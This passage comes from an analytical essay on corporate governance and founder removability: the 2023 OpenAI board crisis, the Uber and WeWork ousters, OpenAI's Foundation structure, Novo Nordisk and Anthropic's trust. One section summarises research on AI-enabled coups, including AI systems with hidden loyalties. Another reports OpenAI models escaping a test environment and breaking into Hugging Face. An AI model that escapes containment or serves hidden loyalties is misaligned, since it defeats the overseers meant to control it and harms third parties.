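OpenAI never published the full report (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024), and the two directors who commissioned it got their seats through the deal that ended the crisis. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had proposed him for the board earlier and Taylor had mentioned that the two had known each other for a long time. But Sutskever knew of no reason to question either director's independence.

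The review also fits poorly with the testimony on safety. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, yet several of McCauley's six incidents involve safety reviews that Altman had allegedly skipped or misdescribed. Both can be true if the directors worried mainly about being misled and less about what the products might do. But Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports that Sutskever's memo also accused Altman of creating an environment unfit for building safe AI, so concerns about trust and safety were probably less separate than the summary suggests.

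### Why the board gave way

Poor preparation explains much of the failure. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. The board's worst mistake was choosing Murati as successor, because she had supplied much of the evidence but would not say so. Toner testified that Murati never told her own team how much her conversations with the directors had mattered. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati's explanation is that the board had not followed a trustworthy process and that the company was close to falling apart. The board gave employees only one vague sentence, and the people who could have explained it to them did not.

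Even with better communication, the dismissal might have failed, because the staff had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported that weekend, in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, that the dismissal had put the sale in doubt. After Altman returned, the sale was back on, for up to $1 billion of stock or possibly more, according to Heeter and Clark in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. Gulf News later reported that it had been completed at the original valuation. Employees' total holdings were worth far more. While Microsoft was discussing hiring the team, OpenAI's chief operating officer put the cost of paying employees for their equity at $25 billion without Sutskever's vested shares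 and $29 billion with them. The lower figure works out at about $32 million per employee, though the real distribution was surely very uneven.

Sutskever is the main evidence against a purely financial explanation. He held about $4 billion of vested shares, apparently more than any other individual, but he voted for the dismissal. He testified that he was not worried about his equity that weekend.

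Microsoft supplied OpenAI's supercomputers, had the right to place 20 of its own people inside the company, and held a licence to OpenAI's technology. Musk's lawyers, in a filing that Heath quotes, describe the licence as covering everything OpenAI developed before or during the agreement, except artificial general intelligence. Rivals would have hired many of the researchers anyway, and Murati urged Nadella on Monday to show public support so that they would not go to Musk or Demis Hassabis. Microsoft, unlike those rivals, could offer the researchers a place to go together and keep working with the same models and computers.

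Toner testified that this offer "changed the calculus" for the directors as they weighed how best to serve the nonprofit's mission (California Insider, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*). Presumably, directors who feared what OpenAI might build could accept a walkout that scattered its staff, but a walkout to Microsoft would have kept the team and the technology together without the nonprofit's control.

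The offer also made resistance safer for Altman. In the first section's illustration, a founder who valued staying at 100 needed a 37% chance of success for resistance to make sense. If an equally good job is waiting, the penalty for failing disappears and that threshold falls to 5%.

*Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella denies having demanded Altman's reinstatement, though he acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring the team over to Microsoft. He also objected to two candidates for the next board who had ties to Microsoft's competitors, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann. She had sat on Facebook's special committee in 2016 and joined OpenAI's board in March 2024. According to GeekWire, Nadella said in his defence that Altman and others had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them.

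Real confidence in Altman is the hardest explanation to test. No employee resigned to carry out the threat, so nobody knows how many would have left. Colleagues and managers could also see who had signed, which makes the signatures unreliable evidence of what employees thought of him. Two of the signatories are known to have thought badly of Altman's management. Murati had complained to him in writing a year earlier and still stood by the criticism in 2026, and Sutskever had wanted him gone. Both said they feared for the company, and Sutskever called his reversal "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. They, at least, signed because of what they thought would happen to OpenAI, and some of the other 745 may have done the same. Many others presumably wanted Altman back because they thought he was good at the job. A secret ballot, held after somebody had guaranteed the share sale, might have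 distinguished the two groups.

I think Microsoft's offer mattered most. One of the directors has testified that it changed the board's thinking, and Murati's texts suggest that resignations alone would not have.

### Did the staff hold Altman to account?

On a more favourable view of the reinstatement, four directors had secretly decided to remove Altman on evidence they had barely checked, and nearly all his employees objected. The employees knew the company better than directors who came in for meetings. A leader who can stay only while 97% of the workforce will follow him is answerable to that workforce, which is arguably a larger and better-informed group than the board.

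This is partly fair as a criticism of the board, but it is an incomplete description of accountability. The employees had not seen the memo or heard about the six incidents, so they could not weigh the charges against Altman, and they had to choose between his return and the possible collapse of their employer. They could bring a chief executive back with a letter, but they had no regular way to remove one. The nonprofit also owed its duty to humanity at large, and employees who held an average of tens of millions of dollars in the company's shares were not neutral representatives of humanity.

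Employees helped hold Altman to account before his dismissal, when Sutskever and Murati took their complaints to the directors. Those complaints had an effect only because OpenAI had a board to receive them.

### Two founders with votes who left anyway

Travis Kalanick at Uber and Adam Neumann at WeWork had the legal protection that Altman lacked, and both lost their jobs.

In June 2017 Uber faced several scandals, including a former engineer's account of sexual harassment and a trade-secrets lawsuit from Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars. Press reports said Kalanick and two allies together held a majority of the votes. On 20 June two partners of the venture firm Benchmark met him in a Chicago hotel and handed him a letter in which five large investors demanded his resignation. Mike Isaac reported in *The New York Times* that the five owned more than a quarter of the stock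 and had about 40% of the votes. They could not outvote him if his allies continued to support him, but they could make their demand public. Uber had lost $2.8 billion the year before and would need more money and eventually a stock-market listing, and neither would be easy if its best-known backers were publicly opposing him. Kalanick resigned that evening.

More than 1,000 employees signed a petition for Kalanick's return, but Uber had over 12,000, and no large company was offering to hire them all. Uber had no successor ready, so a committee of 14 executives ran it for two months until Dara Khosrowshahi took over.

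Removing Kalanick from his executive job took a day, but reducing his voting power took another seven months and required a buyer with billions to spend. He kept his shares, a board seat, and the right to fill two more seats, which he had obtained through a charter amendment in 2016. Benchmark sued him over that amendment in August 2017, and Vice Chancellor Glasscock, the judge in *Frechter*, sent the case to arbitration. In September Kalanick filled both seats without consulting the other directors. The dispute ended after the Japanese group SoftBank sought a large stake and Uber's board tied the deal to a change to one vote per share. When the deal closed in January 2018, Kalanick sold nearly a third of his stock for about $1.4 billion and Benchmark dropped its case.

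Neumann's position was stronger still, because he held a majority of WeWork's votes and could have replaced the whole board. The office-rental company's prospectus of August 2019 proposed giving him 20 votes a share and his wife a part in choosing his successor if he died or became disabled. Investors objected, and the expected valuation fell to well under half of the $47 billion at which SoftBank had invested in January. WeWork could not put off the listing for long, because banks had promised it $6 billion in loans only if the listing raised at least $3 billion. Without money from either, it would run out of cash within months. Neumann had also borrowed about $380 million against his shares. SoftBank, the largest outside investor, turned against him, and on 24 September he stepped down as chief executive, voting for his own replacement. He also accepted a cut from ten votes a share to three.

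The following month SoftBank rescued the company and Neumann gave up the chairmanship. The board received the voting power attached to his shares. In return, SoftBank agreed to buy up to $970 million of his stock, pay him a $185 million consulting fee and lend him about $500 million to repay his banks. SoftBank later backed out of the share purchase, then bought roughly half as much after a lawsuit. WeWork dismissed 2,400 employees that November.

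Neumann's votes were worth very little once WeWork was about to run out of money, and he was offered a fortune to give them up. In the first section's terms, the value of staying had collapsed and the value of leaving quietly was well above zero.

Legal power was therefore not enough to keep Altman out of OpenAI, while investors at Uber and WeWork forced out the founders without a majority of the votes. In all three cases, the outcome depended on the people who supplied what the company couldn't do without. Uber and WeWork needed cash, and the people who had it wanted the founder gone. OpenAI needed researchers and computing power, and the people who could provide or withdraw them wanted Altman back.

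Uber and WeWork are weak evidence of how often investor pressure removes a founder, because founders who ignore their investors and stay rarely get as much coverage. Investors in both companies acted because they thought the founder was costing them money, and Microsoft acted to protect its $13 billion investment in OpenAI. An overseer who wants to remove a commercially successful founder for recklessness should therefore expect investors and suppliers to side with the founder. The overseer's formal power matters most in that situation, and also most needs support arranged in advance.

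### What a board should prepare

Some of what went wrong in November 2023 was avoidable.

1. A successor who has agreed beforehand. This person has to know the reasons for the dismissal, accept them, and defend them to the staff on the first day. A board that reviews its succession plan every year can identify someone without alerting the chief executive that anything unusual is happening.

2. Findings that can survive publicity. Outside lawyers can check the evidence with the people it names and hear the chief executive's reply. Sutskever feared that Altman would use any warning to defeat the inquiry, which is a real difficulty, but the board could have put Altman on paid leave while the lawyers worked.

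3. Terms for staff shares. When a company arranges for investors to buy employees' stock, it can write into the agreement that a change of chief executive is no ground for withdrawing. It cannot guarantee the price of the next sale.

4. Agreements with suppliers. A contract can guarantee computing power through a change of leadership and restrict the supplier from hiring the team as a block for some months afterwards. The restriction would have to be narrow, because agreements between companies not to hire each other's staff can break antitrust law, and California lets employees leave for a competitor whenever they like. A second supplier may be worth more than any clause.

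5. Control of accounts. The board needs someone it trusts who can immediately change who approves payments, publishes in the company's name, and has access to its code and trained models. It should also withhold the power to rehire the person it has just dismissed, which Murati appears to have used within two days.

These preparations would also make a mistaken dismissal harder to reverse. Anyone who thinks OpenAI's board was wrong about Altman will see the walkout as a useful correction, which a well-prepared board could have resisted more easily. An inquiry that hears both sides reduces this risk but does not remove it.

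Most of the list also requires the chief executive's help, since directors do not negotiate cloud contracts or share sales themselves. The list is therefore a fair test of a founder's promise to remain removable. He can arrange all of it while nobody wants him to leave, and he would give up little by doing so. If he declines, his overseers have reason to doubt the promise.

### If AI does the staff's work

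All of this assumes that a company needs its people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, questions that assumption. Anyone who has tried to seize power has needed others, such as soldiers and officials, to cooperate, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. If AI systems can replace these people, their refusal no longer stops the attempt. The report's main concerns are AI systems built to be loyal to one person, openly or in secret, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems. It is mainly about the overthrow of governments, but it counts the heads of AI companies among those who might attempt it, and the same reasoning applies inside a company.

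Staff would have less leverage as AI did more of the work. If 97% of staff left a company where people did all the work, it would lose 97% of its output, but it would lose only about 10% if AI did 90% of the work. The real loss could be much bigger, because the rest of the work may depend on the tenth that people still do, and the few people doing it would then be very hard to defy. But once AI could do that part too, a walkout would hardly matter.

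Replacing most employees with AI systems would help a board in the position of OpenAI's in 2023, because employees could no longer force it to take back a dismissed leader. It would also help a founder who abused his position, because engineers could not stop him by refusing to work, and fewer of them would be there to notice what he was doing. OpenAI's directors learned much of what they knew from two executives and a folder of screenshots. With hardly any human employees to confide in them, directors would have to rely on records of what the AI systems had done, which they could read only if somebody had given them access.

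The leverage that staff lost would pass partly to suppliers of computing power, whose interests are commercial, and partly to whoever instructs the AI systems. A dismissed founder whose credentials still worked could keep running the company through those systems. If the board could revoke his access, he would have no workforce left to rally. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and sharing access to powerful capabilities among several parties. To apply this advice, a founder who wants to stay removable would give his overseers their own access to the company's AI systems and make sure those systems stop taking his orders on the day he is dismissed.

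## A nonprofit parent as overseer: OpenAI and Novo Nordisk

A nonprofit can control a company by owning most of its votes, or by holding a special class of shares that chooses the directors. The nonprofit has no shareholders and its directors usually pick their own successors, so no investor can buy the right to replace them, but nobody else can easily replace them either. They owe their duties to the organisation's purpose. Delaware courts judge how well they perform those duties by the standards for directors of ordinary companies (Foley & Lardner, 2024), which give directors wide discretion.

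A state attorney general enforces a nonprofit's purpose on the public's behalf. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A founder who works under a nonprofit parent may therefore be removable by people he cannot outvote. This arrangement is weak because hardly anyone can make those people act if they do nothing.

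### From the plan of December 2024 to the deal of October 2025

Until October 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit managed the commercial business directly, and in November 2023 its board used that control to dismiss Altman. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation that ran itself, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI wanted more freedom to raise money. The nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder, so Altman would in effect have answered to a board elected by investors.

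In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the board refused. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which could help fend off an unwanted bid, and that companies often issue such rights to "entrench the power of founders". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, quotes this report. It warns that if the nonprofit's directors are loyal mainly to the business, the special rights will do little more than protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

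The attorneys general of Delaware and California were meanwhile reviewing the plan, because the nonprofit was giving up charitable assets. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI retreated and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, attributes this to "engagement and prompting" by her and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta. Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that a coalition of nonprofits and labour leaders had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Not For Private Gain still objected that directors of the new company would have no primary duty to the mission unless its charter imposed one.

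The two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions and agreed in late October not to oppose a revised plan. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the equity, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received 27%, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The concessions partly addressed the objection about duties. On safety and security issues, the commercial company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. On everything else they balance the two, as the directors of any public benefit corporation do.

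### Who appoints the directors, and who can remove them

The Foundation controls the company through its Class N shares, which are separate from its 26% stake. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell the whole stake and still choose the board. The table is based on the company's charter, as Not For Private Gain describes it, and on the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

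| Power | Who holds it | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint commercial directors | The Foundation alone | The Foundation must approve any change and give California 21 days' notice first |
| Remove commercial directors | The Foundation; also two thirds of the shareholder vote, though other shareholders may remove no more than a third of the board in twelve months | The Foundation must approve changes that single out its Class N rights for harm |
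| Stop the release of a model | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation must give California notice of material changes |
| Give up the Class N shares | The Foundation's board | Its directors' duty to the mission |

In both states' documents, the word "sole" describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors but not the power to remove them. But some reports, including Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, describe the removal power as the Foundation's alone.

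Other shareholders would struggle to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. If every ordinary share has one vote and all of them count, they would need about 90% of the shares the Foundation does not own. If Microsoft also refuses, the remaining 47% cannot reach two thirds. The Foundation would also fill any seat that investors emptied. But if it sold its 26%, it could no longer use its votes to block removals, and investors holding two thirds of the shares could remove several directors a year for taking the mission too seriously.

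These rules are about as hard to change as Delaware law allows, because the Foundation has what amounts to a class vote. The company needs the Foundation's approval to change the mission clause, to sell itself or merge, and to issue any new Class N shares or most new shares that vote in board elections. But the Foundation's board can also agree to give these powers away, so the arrangement depends entirely on that board.

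### How Altman could be dismissed today

In October 2025 the commercial company adopted a bylaw requiring a two-thirds vote of its non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive, where previously a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The change became widely known only during Musk's lawsuit, through an analysis by David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Piedmont Exedra identifies as an expert witness for Musk. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) summarises the analysis. The new bylaw resembles the bylaw trick described in the section on Delaware law. Nothing in the summary indicates that Altman asked for the change, and the higher threshold also guards against another rushed vote like the one in 2023.

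By Schizer's count, Altman needs the support of only two other directors to keep his job, which fits a rule that gives Altman a vote. If only non-employees count, as the summary also reports, he needed three of the six then on the board. Two more directors have since joined, so if nobody has left, the commercial board now consists of Altman and eight non-employees. Dismissing him would then take six of those eight votes, so three directors could block it.

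A dismissal would therefore go like this:

1. The commercial board votes. If six non-employee directors agree, Altman loses his job as chief executive and the Foundation need not act.

2. If only five agree, the matter can go to the Foundation's board. On the same assumption it has eleven members, including Altman, and if it follows Delaware's default rule, six votes are always enough. It can remove any commercial director who refused.

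3. The commercial board votes again. With one of the three opponents gone, seven non-employees remain and the five votes are now enough. The Foundation does not even have to find a replacement first.

4. Somebody deals with his board seats. The Foundation can take away the one on the commercial board. His seat on the Foundation's own board depends on the Foundation's bylaws.

Three allies can block a vote on the commercial board, but Altman needs five allies among the Foundation's other ten directors to be safe from the Foundation as well. He is easier to remove than the two-thirds bylaw alone suggests, provided that the Foundation's directors are willing to overrule fellow board members.

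The bylaw makes dismissing a chief executive harder than rehiring one. Unless OpenAI's bylaws provide otherwise, an ordinary majority of the commercial board can appoint a chief executive, so five of nine directors could bring back someone whom six had voted out. Neither state's published conditions mention the vote needed to dismiss the chief executive. If the company raised that threshold again, Delaware could expect advance notice, since it asked to be told of significant governance changes. California's notice rule would probably not apply.

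### Two boards with mostly the same members

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the commercial board. As Foundation directors, these nine are supposed to judge whether their own decisions on the commercial board serve the mission. In 2025, Transformer described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

The states tried to manage the overlap between the boards by requiring every director who serves on both to attend a yearly training session on the duties of each role. The commercial company's chief compliance officer provides the training, with outside lawyers. A majority of the commercial directors must also be independent, but the commercial board decides who qualifies. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that the two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to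 feature on its website. Altman is the only director on OpenAI's payroll, so the board meets the requirement if "independent" only means not being on the payroll.

Two directors sit only on the Foundation's board. The states' conditions bar Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, from joining the commercial board, but he may attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors receive. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined in September 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that Christiano is also a non-voting observer on the commercial board.

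The states had required a second separate director by late October 2026, and his appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline. Delaware asked for two directors who are not on the commercial board. California's wording refers to a "current" director, which could have meant moving someone off the commercial board. That would have reduced the overlap between the boards more than adding a newcomer did.

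In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there is a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify and said that his joining was not an endorsement. A founder who wanted a compliant overseer would be unlikely to have picked him. But neither he nor Kolter has a vote when the commercial board decides whether to dismiss Altman. Their votes count only if the matter reaches the Foundation, where they need the support of four directors who serve on both boards to reach six votes.

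The Foundation's financial interest in OpenAI is another reason to doubt that it would act. Its stake was worth nearly $200 billion by September 2026, so if dismissing Altman cut the company's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion. By comparison, it had planned to give away at least $1 billion over the year. It also holds a warrant, a right to more shares, that pays out only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The law allows its directors to accept such losses for the sake of the mission, but they would still have to explain them to the charities they fund.

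### The committee that can stop a release

The Foundation can respond to a single dangerous decision with a milder step than dismissal. Its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards for a model or halt the model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The commercial company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

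Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for delays twice. He said it had caused other delays by requesting more information before a final review, and that he had met no resistance. This is the best evidence that the Foundation's oversight is real, but it comes from the committee's own chairman. He gave few details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delays hurt OpenAI's interests or suited them.

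Stokel-Walker explains that under OpenAI's safety framework, a group of staff assesses each model, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough. Unless the committee intervenes, Altman makes the decision.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After a server crashed on 4 July, staff fixed it and resumed the tests three days later. Not For Private Gain, which gives this timeline, could not establish whether anyone had told the committee. OpenAI replied that the committee is overseeing its investigation. The damage happened during internal testing, so there was no release for the committee to halt. The committee's remit also covers model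 development, but it can use that power only if it learns what is happening.

The critics found no sign that the Foundation employs anyone to oversee the business, and as of September it had no chief executive of its own. The states' conditions should make this easy to fix. The commercial company must lend the Foundation staff and give it access to research free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the commercial company "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so his testimony may be less damning than the critics think. It is still an odd description, because the Foundation can dismiss the whole commercial board.

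### What the attorneys general and the courts can enforce

Neither attorney general can dismiss Altman. California can take a breach of its agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. When the Foundation wants to approve a change of control or weaken its own rights, the 21 days' notice gives Bonta time to go to court, with experts the Foundation pays for, but it does not give him a veto.

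Both states can also sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that, in principle, this covers failing to remove a commercial director who undermines it. Such a case would be hard to win because the Foundation's board could usually show that it had discussed the matter and had a reason for keeping the director. The threat of a lawsuit is probably more useful than the lawsuit itself. OpenAI gave up its original plan without a court order, and in July 2026 Bracy reported that California's attorney general had confirmed an ongoing investigation of the company.

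Musk tried to get a court to do what the overseers had not. After the October deal, his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct". Musk asked for Altman's removal and for as much as $134 billion in damages, payable to the nonprofit (Bloomberg, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). The jury rejected his case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury's findings did not bind Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had the final decision, but Musk lost.

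As a rule, only an attorney general or a nonprofit's own directors can sue to enforce its purpose. But Musk was one of OpenAI's main early donors, and his claims reached a jury even though two attorneys general had accepted the restructuring. A donor can therefore at least get a hearing, though it is unclear how much more a donor can achieve. OpenAI argued that Musk waited too long to sue and had done the same things he complained of. If either argument decided the case, a donor who sued promptly might do better, although few people have given an AI company enough money to try.

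### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI has filed initial paperwork to go public, possibly in 2027 or earlier. Bracy and her co-author, Orson Aguilar, belong to a coalition of more than 50 organisations that asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI disclose how the Foundation's powers could affect investors. In its letter, the coalition treats nonprofit control as a financial risk to shareholders, but that control benefits anyone who wants Altman to stay removable. Honest disclosure serves both groups, because investors who know the terms when they buy shares have less ground to challenge those terms later.

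By September 2026 OpenAI had not confirmed that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract would survive a listing. Under the existing rules, the Foundation must normally approve any new shares that vote in board elections. Weakening its rights would also require its approval, after notice to California. But the underwriters who sell the shares may ask for concessions, and the Foundation's directors would consider those requests while also serving as directors of the company that wants the money. New shares would also reduce the Foundation's 26% stake, making it easier for investors to reach the two-thirds vote needed to remove directors.

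### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces a board

Denmark has far more experience with companies of this kind. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which makes the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. Through a holding company, the foundation owns about 28% of the equity, nearly the same fraction as the OpenAI Foundation owns of OpenAI, but it has about 77% of the votes because its unlisted shares carry ten times as many votes as those on the stock market. A public agency, the Danish Business Authority, supervises such foundations and can remove their directors in serious cases.

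In May 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. The share price had more than halved since mid-2024. Its American rival Eli Lilly was taking customers, and trial results for a new obesity drug had disappointed investors. Officially, Jørgensen and the board had agreed on the change. At the same time Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chairman, who had run Novo Nordisk until the end of 2016, began to attend board meetings as an observer. Mike Doustdar, who had led the company's international business, took over as chief executive in August and announced 9,000 job cuts in September.

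The foundation then wanted a largely new board. The company's chairman, Helge Lund, and his colleagues preferred to add some members and keep others for continuity. When talks failed, Lund and six other directors announced on 21 October that they would not stand again. Kasim Kutay, who runs the foundation's holding company, was the only shareholder-elected director who stayed, along with the directors elected by employees. Shareholders made Sørensen chairman on 14 November, a result the foundation could guarantee with its 77% of the votes.

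Sørensen explained the overhaul by saying that the board had been too slow to grasp how the American market was changing. Critics disliked the concentration of power, since one man would now chair both the company and the foundation that is supposed to oversee it. Outside investors own about 72% of the equity but could not have stopped the overhaul. The foundation's own votes had put the previous directors on the board, so it shared some responsibility for the board's slowness.

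The Novo Nordisk episode is good evidence that a foundation can change a company's leadership and make the change last. Six months passed between the announcement of Jørgensen's departure and the arrival of the new board, and no staff revolt reversed the change. An internal successor was available, and nobody offered to hire the whole workforce. The foundation had enough votes to replace the directors without persuading them. OpenAI's Foundation has comparable legal power, but most of the people who would have to use it are also directors of the commercial company.

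Novo Nordisk is weaker evidence about the case that matters most for AI, which is whether an overseer would dismiss a chief executive who was making the company a great deal of money in a dangerous way. The events of 2025 did not test this, because the foundation acted after the share price had collapsed, when it and the investors both had an interest in new management.

### Do foundations replace managers less often?

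Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and three colleagues compared Danish foundation-owned companies with others in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). On average, the foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Thomsen and his colleagues interpret this as patience. It could equally be entrenchment, since a foundation has no shareholders of its own to complain when a mediocre manager stays. The companies' longer survival is evidence against the most severe entrenchment, but companies that end up owned by a foundation had often already done well under a founder.

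In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen used data from 2003 to 2008 to measure how separately 113 Danish companies were run from the foundations that owned them. They call this separation managerial distance. Companies with greater distance were more profitable. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a more distant foundation board sees the company much as an outside owner would and judges its managers on results. The correlation does not prove that separation causes higher profit, and profit is not what OpenAI's Foundation is supposed to maximise.

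That explanation should still apply to safety, because it concerns whether overseers can look at managers' decisions from outside. By that standard, OpenAI's two boards have very little separation. Novo Nordisk's became less separate in November 2025, when Sørensen became chair of both. OpenAI could separate its boards further without changing its charter by having several of the nine shared directors serve on only one board. The states' conditions already allow this, and the Foundation's board can do it by appointing different people to the commercial company's board.

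## A trust that elects the board: Anthropic

Anthropic separates its overseers from its directors, whereas most of the people who could overrule OpenAI's board also sit on it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company and no seats on the board. This arrangement is closer than OpenAI's to the separation that Hansmann and Thomsen found at Denmark's more profitable foundation-owned companies. However, the trust has not publicly tried to remove a chief executive, so the only evidence of its power is its rules.

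### How the trust got four seats

Anthropic created the trust in 2023, at the end of a fundraising round. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company amended its charter to create a new class of stock, Class T, held only by the trust. The trust would use this stock to elect a growing number of directors, reaching a majority of the board by 2027.

The lawyers who designed the trust, among them John Morley of Yale, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They wrote that because Anthropic saw the trust as "a kind of modest experiment", they built in a failsafe that allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow over time because the company would have more experience with the trust and its technology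 would be more powerful.

The first director the trust elected was Jay Kreps, a software executive, who joined the board in 2024. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026. It chose Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, and then Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, who joined in April.

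The trust's directors outnumbered the others for only a few weeks, because Kreps resigned in May. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) presumes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that he had a conflict of interest. The trust had still not replaced him in late October, when the company published its prospectus.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company and a few existing holders sold 1.127 billion of them at $83 each (Anthropic (2026)). The buyers received one vote per share, but those votes decide very little, as the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows.

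| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | None |
| F | The Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None |
| E | Employees, except the co-founders | A few limited matters | None |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
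| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Founder LLC has seven members: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of them can direct its vote. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares.

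This class is new. Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, and the company had to ask its shareholders to approve the change (The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*). Under the charter before the listing, according to loops, ordinary shareholders elected the two Amodeis, and investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital. The general vote now fills all three seats, so the founders have gained control of the seat investors used to fill.

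Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but their Class N shares give them no say in choosing directors. Those shares generally become Class A if an unrelated buyer acquires them.

### Dismissing Amodei as chief executive

The power to dismiss Dario Amodei rests with the board's seven directors, or six while the trust's fourth seat is empty. The trustees cannot dismiss him themselves. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the prospectus expressly states that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The Founder LLC has no vote on his dismissal either, because its 50.1% applies to questions put to shareholders, and the board appoints officers. Anthropic has no reported equivalent of the SpaceX clause that names the founder as chief executive.

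Under Delaware's default rules, four of the seven directors must attend for a meeting to count, and a decision needs a majority of those present. Suppose the four directors elected by the trust want to dismiss Amodei, and the other three, including Amodei himself, do not.

| Situation | Directors present | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seats filled, everyone attends | 7 | 4 | Dismissed, 4–3 |
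| One trust seat empty, everyone attends | 6 | 4 | Not dismissed, 3–3 |
| One trust seat empty, Amodei leaves the room | 5 | 3 | Dismissed, 3–2 |
| One trust seat empty, his side stays away | 3 | – | No valid meeting |
| All seats filled, his side stays away | 4 | 3 | Dismissed, 4–0 |

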